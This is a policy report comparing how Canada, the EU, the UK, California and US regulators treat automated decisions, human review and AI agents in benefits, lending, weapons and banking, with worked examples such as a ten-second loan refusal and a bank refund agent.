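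| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **96** |

The system scores 96 out of 169, or 57%. The percentage determines its level, and the level determines many of the department's duties:

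| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision | Approval needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Only a person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Only a person | Treasury Board |

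The duties in this table are from the directive's 2023 text. The Government of Canada updated the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The Secretariat's current instructions still provide for more human involvement at higher levels.

At 57%, the benefits system is at level III. But the department can earn a deduction for its efforts to reduce risk, such as consulting experts, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. These answers are worth up to 77 points. If the department gets at least 80% of them, it can take 15% off the risk score. In whole points it needs 62:

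- With 61 points for mitigation, there is no deduction. The score stays at 96, or 57%, and the system is at level III.
- With 62 points, the score falls to 96 × 0.85 = 81.6, or 48%, and the system is at level II.

A single point therefore determines whether the department could let the system refuse sickness benefit without an official. That point might come from one more consultation, which may do little for a person wrongly refused benefit. The point matters only for systems near a boundary between levels. For the boundary between levels II and III, those are systems with raw scores from 51% to about 59%.

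Gaps in the department's knowledge can have the same effect. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for measures it can't confirm, but for questions about risk it can understate the risk. If the benefits team couldn't answer questions that should have added 11 points, its score would be 85, or 50%, and the system would be at level II without any deduction.

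Whether a system will assist or replace human judgement is one of many factors that can raise its score. The resulting level then limits how much autonomy the system may have. Suppose the department wants the system to decide by itself, and the new answers add six points. The score is now 102, or 87 after the deduction, which is 51%. This puts the system back at level III, where only a person may make the final decision. The department would have to leave that decision to a person or change the project enough to lower its score.

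### The United States: a threshold for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense has used autonomy as a threshold since 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Under the version revised in January 2023, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a ship that an operator has selected is therefore semi-autonomous, no matter how sophisticated its guidance is.

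The directive classifies a weapon that chooses its own targets as autonomous even if a human supervises it and can override it. This threshold is nearly the same as the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer no longer needs human approval to act.

An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

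The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean deciding where and when to activate a weapon without approving each shot. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people sometimes say it does.

Under the directive, whether an autonomous weapon needs senior review depends on its authority as well as its autonomy, including what it may attack, with what kind of force and for what purpose. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against incoming missiles, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming a drone's radio. A ship's defensive gun may have to fire before anyone could approve the shot, but it is permitted to target only missiles and other objects.

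Autonomy works fairly well as a threshold for weapons because almost any weapon can do serious harm. It would work badly across the whole economy, because some autonomous systems pose little risk and some that only advise pose a lot. A spam filter acts on thousands of messages without approval but usually does little harm, while a system that recommends prison sentences can do serious harm even if it never acts by itself. A bank regulator that copied the Pentagon's approach would have to add limits based on how much money a decision involves and whether it can be reversed.

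### One benefits system under two laws

The sickness benefit system shows how far the EU and Canadian designs can diverge. The table compares several versions of it and two related systems. All the EU results follow examples or principles in the European Commission's draft.

| What the system does | EU | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarises medical reports, which an official must review before deciding | Exempt | Needs a score |
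| Flags applications that may be fraudulent, for an official to investigate | High-risk | Needs a score |
| Recommends whether to pay | High-risk | Level II or III in the worked example |
| Decides whether to pay | High-risk | Level III in the worked example, so an official must decide |
| Decides who gets a reduction in tax | Outside the benefits category | Needs a score |
| Assesses companies' claims for costs | Outside the benefits category | Needs a score |

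Much of the difference comes from who assesses the stakes. EU legislators assessed them in advance for whole categories of systems. They judged that people who depend on public benefits are often vulnerable, so a system that decides on a small housing supplement is in the same tier as one that decides on a benefit that provides a person's entire income. A tax reduction might be worth more than either, but the Act doesn't count it as a benefit. In Canada, the department assesses each system by answering questions about the stakes, including how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The two benefit systems can therefore be treated differently in Canada, but only if the department answers accurately.

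Annex III's benefits category also leaves out companies, because it protects *natural persons*, meaning human beings. The Canadian government, by contrast, counts businesses among the clients its directive covers.

The two designs also differ in whether safeguards can lower a system's risk tier. An EU provider that builds excellent safeguards has met its duties but stays in the high-risk tier, while a Canadian department with the same safeguards may move down a level and have fewer duties. This gives Canadian departments a reason to invest in safeguards early. However, a level II system may have had a level III score before the deduction, so anyone comparing two Canadian systems should look at the raw scores as well as the levels.

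Neither the EU nor Canada is consistently stricter about autonomy. The EU's high-risk tier requires oversight but doesn't require a person to make every final decision, although data protection law may restrict fully automated ones. Canada requires a person to make the final decision at level III but lets the system decide alone at level II. An agency that wanted to fully automate sickness benefit decisions would face heavy duties in the EU. Canada would either prohibit this or impose comparatively light duties, depending on a few points in the system's impact score.

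### Do self-assessed exemptions let risky systems through?

An EU provider decides for itself, without prior approval from any authority, whether its system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption. Claiming the exemption frees both the provider and its customers from the high-risk duties, so the provider has an incentive to understate the system's importance. The people the system affects are poorly placed to object, since they may not know it exists.

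A provider must document why its system is exempt and enter the system in an EU database, which is the main public check on the exemption. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have abolished this registration. The EU's data protection authorities objected that providers would then be more likely to claim the exemption wrongly. Legislators kept the register but dropped the requirement that providers publish a short summary of their reasons, so the public can see which condition a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies.

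Defenders of self-assessment can point out that national authorities can still demand the provider's full assessment, reclassify the system, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. Checking every assessment in advance would be slow. A translation tool for benefit forms might wait months even if its approval was never in doubt. The EU has already had to delay the high-risk rules, partly because national authorities weren't ready.

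The profiling rule is a better defence, because it keeps many of the most worrying systems in the high-risk tier whatever their providers say about them. The credit-scoring software in Engin and Hand's example, which drifted from advising to deciding, would be high-risk under the AI Act from the start, because scoring a person's creditworthiness is both a listed use and a form of profiling. Its provider couldn't avoid that classification by calling the software "decision support", and the later drift wouldn't change it. The same is true of most software that ranks benefit claimants by their risk of fraud.

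The criticism is much stronger for tools that handle information without evaluating anyone. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for benefits officials, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But the provider assesses the tool before it goes on sale and has little control over what officials do afterwards. If they have 40 cases a day, they may stop opening the reports. Someone could then lose their benefit because a summary left out a diagnosis, even though the provider's assessment was honest and the software hasn't changed.

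This example is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's principle that a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring human involvement. The Commission exempts the system partly because summarising is a limited task, but it also relies on the official's review. It makes a similarly fine distinction between two chatbots. A chatbot that gives an official facts about an applicant, such as her age, is exempt, while one that answers legal questions about her case is high-risk. A question such as "How many years has she paid contributions?" could fall into either category if the answer depends on which years legally count.

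The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so there is no enforcement record to show how often providers will misuse the exemption. The fines may deter less than they seem to, because they apply only when a provider misclassifies a system in order to avoid the rules. A provider with a plausible reading of "preparatory" can claim it made an honest mistake.

Canada also relies on self-assessment, but with more outside scrutiny. Projects at level II or above must undergo peer review, according to a Government of Canada guide, and departments must publish their final results. A department could still underestimate a system's risks, especially given the rule about unknown answers, and a system that scores 25% or less doesn't need peer review. But someone who doubts a department's classification can read the published assessment and challenge it, whereas someone who doubts an EU provider's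 exemption would first have to persuade an authority to ask for the reasons.

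## When does human involvement take a system outside the rules?

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk tier of the EU's AI Act, but it can often take one outside parts of data protection law. The EU, the UK and California have stricter rules for important decisions that software makes alone, and those rules don't apply if a person plays a real part in each decision. US medical device law has a similar exemption for software that advises clinicians. The data protection and device laws each need a test of how much the person must do.

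An invented loan refusal helps to compare the tests. A woman applies to a bank for a small loan. The bank buys her credit score from a credit bureau, and its software recommends refusing her because the score is too low. An employee sees her name, her score and the word "refuse" on his screen, and confirms the refusal after ten seconds. He is trained in credit scoring and has the authority to approve the loan. He agreed with 997 of the software's last 1,000 recommendations to refuse.

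### The EU: Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing.

Article 22 protects people only when there is a decision, the decision is "based solely on automated processing" (which includes profiling), and it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

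The GDPR doesn't define "decision". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice read the word broadly enough to include any measure that significantly affects someone, even if it doesn't change their legal rights.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so human involvement can take a decision outside it. The 2017 guidelines from European data protection authorities call for that involvement to be meaningful and, as Rijo quotes them, "not a token review". If any involvement counted, a reviewer's single click would be enough to avoid Article 22.

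A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an agency refuses a benefit. Similarly significant effects are harder to define, but the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. Even a temporary measure can qualify. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000, partly because its software suspended drivers suspected of fraud. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" and blocked drivers' lost income. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

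A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the CJEU confirmed that this is so even if nobody objects. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

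The firm must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles the firm actually applied. Rijo explains that a firm that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to an authority or court and can't simply refuse to answer.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these rules. It wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which firms may automate decisions, and to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Article 22 is still in force in the EU, according to EdLaw's legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making*.

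### When a court looked at the reviewers

In an earlier Dutch case, Uber used human review as a defence against drivers who argued that software had decided to close their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its "Operational Risk team" made the decision, according to EU Law Analysis (2021), and the court of first instance accepted this.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. Uber said that employees in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software signalled possible fraud. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it could not show that their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases where the team contacted a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, describes the ruling as a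 rejection of Uber's attempt to rely on humans in the loop.

The important point was that Uber couldn't prove what its reviewers did. The bank in the loan case would have the same problem. Its records would show that an employee clicked "confirm", how long he took and how often he agreed with the software, but none of that is evidence that he assessed the application.

### When the score is already the decision

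Even a careful human review may come too late. In the 2023 CJEU case, a lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

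The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU found that the credit score met all three conditions. "Decision" was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA produced the score automatically by profiling the loan applicant. The score affected people significantly, because the German court had found that a low one led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score was therefore a decision in its own right, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

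The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would never have to explain its scores. The lender might have to explain its refusal, but it usually couldn't give the applicant the explanation she was entitled to, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In the loan case, the credit bureau could no longer rely on the bank's employee to keep it outside Article 22, perhaps even if he studied every file. If the score were accurate, a careful reviewer might also agree with it 997 times in 1,000, so a low score would still lead to refusal in almost all cases.

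The ruling has some awkward limits. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, considers it unclear whether a score is a decision at all, and notes that the CJEU relied heavily on the German court's description of what lenders do. "Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, and a bureau may not know how each customer uses its scores. The same score could be an automated decision when one bank applies it as a cut-off, but only information when another weighs it against income and savings. It is also uncertain how far the ruling extends to a bank that calculates its own scores. The broad reading of "decision" would still apply, but the argument about a gap between two companies would not.

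### The UK: "no meaningful human involvement"

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under them, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts into law roughly what the European guidelines already said about token reviews.

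UK firms may now make significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains the test in draft guidance of March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

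- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, since the designer finishes long before any particular person applies. Typing in the data doesn't count either. Firms must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which can be too complex for a reviewer to challenge.

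In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, but an HR manager makes the decision to issue a warning after reviewing the data. In another, a bank's software makes the decision to raise customers' credit limits, and a person reviews only the cases that customers challenge.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls that later review human *intervention*, which people have a right to after an automated decision. Human *involvement* happens while the decision is being made and determines whether the rules apply. A bank that offers excellent appeals has provided a safeguard, but its decisions are still automated.

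The ICO also leaves out some software because it makes no decision of its own. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept, the checkout only applies the shop's rule. A bank couldn't use this argument for the loan refusal just because a manager had chosen the minimum score, since the software still has to evaluate the applicant's data to work out whether she reaches it.

The guidance is not yet final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes its work on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is to follow.

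### California: replacing human decisions

California regulates computer systems that use people's personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". From 1 January 2027, businesses that use these systems for significant decisions, including decisions about lending, housing and jobs, must give people notice beforehand, explain on request how they used them, and in many cases let people opt out.

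An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. That would probably have included the loan software even with a diligent reviewer. CalChamber (2025), which represents California businesses, argued that the regulator lacked the authority to go that far and should limit the opt-out to decisions made without human involvement. The final rules largely adopt that limit.

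The rules also define human involvement, which makes the exemption harder to claim. The reviewer must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025), analyse that output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. All three are required, so an experienced credit officer who looks only at the score doesn't meet the definition.

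A real bank loan might fall outside these rules regardless of human involvement, because California's privacy act exempts personal information already subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. The comparison below leaves out that exemption so that California's test of human involvement applies.

### The medical parallel: can the clinician check the advice?

US law uses a similar device for medical software. Since 2016, some software that advises health professionals has not counted as a medical device, which frees its maker from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

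- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

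The FDA explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. For the last condition, it expects developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and what data they are based on, and to show clinicians the relevant patient information, including what is missing. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician has no time to check it. The revised guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

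If a program recommends an antibiotic and displays the patient's test results, allergies and the guideline it followed, a doctor can work through the same steps and disagree. A program that finds tumours in scans fails the first condition, so it can't use the exemption however carefully a radiologist checks its results. Congress decided in advance that human review would not be enough for analysis of scans.

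The FDA's test also applies at a different time from the privacy tests. It concerns what the software's design allows a professional to do, so a developer can apply it before selling the product. The program doesn't become a medical device if a doctor later accepts every recommendation without reading it.

### The tests applied to the ten-second refusal

| | EU | UK | California | US clinical software |
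| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What keeps a system outside the stricter rules | More than a token review | Meaningful human involvement | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Four conditions, including that a professional can independently review the basis of the advice |
| What counts as evidence | What reviewers do, and how strongly a lender relies on a score | What the reviewer does in each case | What the reviewer knows, does and has authority to do | The software's design and intended use |
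| Otherwise | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards | Notice, access and often an opt-out | Medical device rules |
| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | December 2016 |

No court or regulator has ruled on the invented loan, but the answers under the tests are fairly clear. The next table applies the tests to the original case and three variations. The last column shows whether the software would count as advice if loans had a rule similar to the FDA's condition about independent review.

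| What happens at the bank | EU | UK | California | FDA-style test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The employee sees only the score and confirms in ten seconds | Automated | Automated | Automated | Not advice |
| He could open the full file, but confirms in ten seconds without doing so | Automated | Automated | Automated | Probably advice |
| He reads the file, considers her income and debts, and refuses | Human decision | Human decision | Human decision | Probably advice |
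| He reads the file and disagrees, but has no power to approve the loan | Automated | Automated | Automated | Probably advice |

The EU column covers only the bank's refusal. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the credit bureau's score could be an automated decision in all four rows.

In the original case, the employee's training and authority aren't enough to take the system outside the rules. The ICO expects him to consider the data behind the score, and California requires him to consider other relevant information, but he has done neither. The bank could pass an FDA-style test by improving the screen, even if he kept working the same way. That test is easier to apply and gives developers more certainty, but it wouldn't detect the bank's actual problem, which is that he doesn't consider this information.

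A ten-second review can be long enough. None of these laws sets a minimum time, and an employee could properly refuse an applicant within seconds if the file showed that she was 15. A long review may be worthless if the reviewer spends the time on another task. Speed and high agreement with the system are still reasons to look more closely. In 2019, the ICO wanted firms to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Such decisions might count as solely automated. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that they could overrule the system without being penalised.

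### Does the exemption encourage nominal reviewers?

There is a good case for lighter rules where people really make the decision. If an HR manager uses software to check an employee's lateness record and then issues a warning, the employee can already argue with someone who understands the case and can change the outcome, so extra notices and opt-outs would add little. Without an exemption, the rules might also cover every spreadsheet that influences a decision. Firms would also have less reason to pay for proper review, since their duties would be the same with or without it.

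Nominal human review costs much less than real review. Suppose the bank refuses 100,000 applications a year and pays its reviewers £15 an hour. Spending ten seconds on each refusal takes about 278 hours and costs about £4,200, while spending ten minutes on each costs £250,000. If nobody checks how thorough the reviews are, the bank gets the same legal benefit from both.

An article in the National Law Review tells businesses that sufficient human involvement lets them use AI decision systems in California while avoiding "burdensome compliance activities". The advice is accurate, and a firm could follow it by giving its reviewers more time or just by adding a button for them to click.

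UK figures are consistent with both real and nominal human involvement. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO observes that many firms classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that people remain involved in many of them. But firms with nominal reviewers would choose the same label. In a separate survey of organisations using AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Both figures are self-reported and don't show what the checks involved.

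Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports the ICO's finding that many employers probably rely on solely automated decisions in recruitment and need more safeguards than they have.

A nominal reviewer can leave people worse off than a decision that is openly automated. If the bank admits that software refused the loan, a UK applicant can ask for a human to look at the case and can contest the result. The bank won't offer her these rights if it treats the ten-second click as a human decision, even though nobody properly considered her application. EPIC, a US privacy group, has criticised the ICO's guidance for addressing an "extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making, limited to consequential decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

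Open automation may also be affordable. If 5% of the bank's refused applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the reviews would cost £37,500, far less than the cost of spending ten minutes on every case. The UK's new rules make this choice easier because the bank no longer needs an exception to the ban. In the EU it would still need one, probably the contract exception. But this approach relies on applicants to object, and many people who are wrongly refused will assume the decision was correct.

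For the exemption to be worth keeping, the firm should have to prove that it qualifies, because the applicant never sees the employee's screen and can't know how long he spent on her case. The Amsterdam court expected Uber to produce the evidence, and the ICO wants firms to record how a person was involved in each decision. For the bank, a useful record would include which parts of the file the employee opened and why he agreed with the software. These legal definitions don't establish whether such a reviewer would catch the software's mistakes, but experiments can test this.

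## Do existing bank controls cover AI systems with limited autonomy?

Banks use reviewers to catch their software's mistakes, but they also test the software before using it and check the results afterwards. For statistical software, they do this testing and checking through model risk management. Its methods were developed around models that give a person a number to use, such as a credit score. These methods fit AI agents less well, even agents with little autonomy.

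### How model risk management works

US banks built much of their current practice on the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance came after the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how much losses would coincide under stress, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker.

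The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. One part takes in data and assumptions, a second does the calculation, and a third reports the result as useful business information. Models cause harm mainly when they are wrong or when people use a sound model for something it wasn't designed to do.

When a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default, it first enters the model in an *inventory*, a list with enough information to understand the risks of each of its models. It then judges the model's *materiality*, meaning how much depends on it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 document, materiality combines the model's purpose with its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. A model that estimates losses on $2 billion of loans would need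 thorough checks. For a model that only forecasts branch visits, the bank might just track its performance and watch for new uses.

*Validation* normally comes before first use. Validators examine the model's design, data and assumptions, and compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted 300 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 420 of them defaulted, the bank would have to find out why, and might need to rebuild the model. A bank that urgently needs a model can start using it before validation is complete, but should limit its use or watch it more closely. *Monitoring* continues the comparison after launch, because customers and markets change.

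Supervisors also want *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that a model's users can't provide this alone, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a lending team with sales targets has little reason to report that a model approves too many loans.

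### Three assumptions that an agent can break

Suppose the same bank uses an AI agent to handle complaints about fees. The agent runs on another company's language model. It reads each complaint, checks the customer's account and pays refunds of up to $100 by itself. An employee must approve anything larger. The agent's authority and autonomy are both limited, but it still doesn't fit the usual checks.

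Validation relies on the bank continuing to use the model it tested. The bank decides when to change its default model, but the supplier may update the refund agent's language model without asking, and the agent may answer the same complaint differently on different days. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and investment firms, agrees that approval before deployment is insufficient for systems whose effective capabilities may change afterwards (GFMA, 2026).

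Validation also assumes a defined output that the bank can compare with what later happens. For example, the bank can eventually check a prediction of default against whether the borrower defaulted. But if an AI system wrongly refuses a refund, the bank may never find out, because the customer may give up.

The refund agent also produces a series of steps instead of one number. If it takes six steps, gets each one right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole case right 89% of the time (0.98^6). Testing each step separately would make the agent look more reliable than it is. JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation* therefore recommends testing the whole workflow, including the agent's tools, memory and interactions with other systems.

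The remaining assumption is that a person uses the output. A model as defined in 2011 produces a report, which somebody can read before the bank acts. But the bank pays small refunds without anyone first reading the agent's conclusions.

Limiting autonomy helps only with the lack of a human user. Requiring an employee to approve every refund would give the agent a human user again, but the supplier could still change the agent overnight, and the bank would still struggle to find the customers it had wrongly denied refunds.

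### How US guidance left agents out

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. They also withdrew several related documents, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

The new guidance keeps the main steps of model risk management but applies them more lightly. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also narrows the definition of a model to exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

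The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change. Banks still have to control these tools, and a footnote in the Federal Reserve version says that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine which controls suit tools outside the guidance. The agencies also planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

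The agencies drew this boundary by type of technology, which gives some odd results:

| Invented system | Does the April 2026 guidance apply? | Likely harm from mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical model that declines loan applications automatically | Yes | High |
| Fixed rules that move money between customers' accounts | No, because they are simple rules | High |
| Language model that drafts internal memos | No, because it is generative AI | Low |
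| The refund agent | No, because it is agentic AI | Low for one refund, possibly high in total |

Of the four systems, the guidance applies only to the loan model, which has the most autonomy. It doesn't cover even the memo writer, which has almost no autonomy. A bank therefore can't bring an agent back under the guidance by limiting its autonomy so that an employee must approve everything it does.

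The exclusion is defensible because statistical validation doesn't suit language models well, and supervisors who insisted on it might have got a lot of paperwork and little safety. The American Banker contributor accepts that the old framework was slowing down careful use of AI, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it.

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. Some US agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean AI since that autumn, so the bulletin covers ordinary banking software as well as the most advanced systems. The OCC used AI to help write the framework, and a person reviewed and approved it.

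The OCC's framework is for examiners, the officials who inspect banks, and creates no binding requirements. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework also creates no separate category of AI risk, so problems with the refund agent would fall under risks that banks already manage. Overpaying customers would be an operational risk, and treating some groups of customers unfairly would be a compliance risk.

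The OCC suggests classifying a system by the potential consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

The example is a good correction to the April guidance. The simple payment agent might fall outside that guidance both because it is agentic and because it follows fixed rules, yet it is the one the OCC now tells examiners could be more dangerous. But "transfer of agency" mixes autonomy with authority. An examiner would still need to ask separately whether a person approves each payment and how large a payment can be.

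The law firm Morrison Foerster lists more detailed factors in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), including whether a decision can be reversed, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data is, how broad the system's permissions are, and how the system links to others. A bank may assess these factors before deployment and again after a material change.

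The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six "pillars". The last column applies them to the invented refund agent.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | The refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Which actions the system has permission to take | It may refund fees to the customer who paid them, up to $100 |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | The bank loses money, or customers lose refunds they deserve |
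| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment system rejects larger refunds unless an employee has approved them |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | A named manager receives daily figures |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Staff can switch the agent off and handle complaints themselves |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Auditors submit test complaints that should trigger the limit |

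The framework also offers an illustrative method of sorting systems into risk tiers, which banks are free to ignore.

The framework may matter more in practice than its legal status suggests, because banks that know what their examiners have read will prepare for the same questions. The 2011 document was also officially guidance, but American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule. Still, an examiner who finds that a bank can't switch off its refund agent can't demand an off switch on the basis of the framework alone. The examiner would need to show a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The framework also guides only OCC examiners, so it doesn't cover the many banks with other supervisors.

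### The UK: existing duties apply to agents

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) bases its approach on the activity, so it doesn't have to decide whether an agent counts as a model. Its statement of 24 November 2026, *Our approach to Agentic AI*, is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for obeying the rules even if an outside supplier built the firm's AI. According to Albu, the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and which controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress. If a UK bank used the refund agent, it would have to comply with the Consumer Duty from the first day of use.

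The UK approach is clearer than the US approach about whether a bank must act, but less helpful about what it must do, because a duty to avoid foreseeable harm doesn't specify how to test a system that changes every month. The FCA has begun to add detail. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator has given firms examples of good and poor practice and wants agents to have clear limits.

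The FCA worries most about agents that move money, which may belong to a bank's customers or to the bank itself. A bank's usual security checks establish that the right customer has logged in. If an agent is acting for the customer, the bank also needs to know whether she agreed to the payment. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what it has permission to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments from agents, and what liability they would take on if they did.

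The FCA has also written guidance for consumers. Business Quarter reports that the guidance describes several ways to give an agent authority, such as approving every transaction or letting the agent act within limits set in advance. Limits give little protection if the consumer sets them too high.

### When does a product need authorisation?

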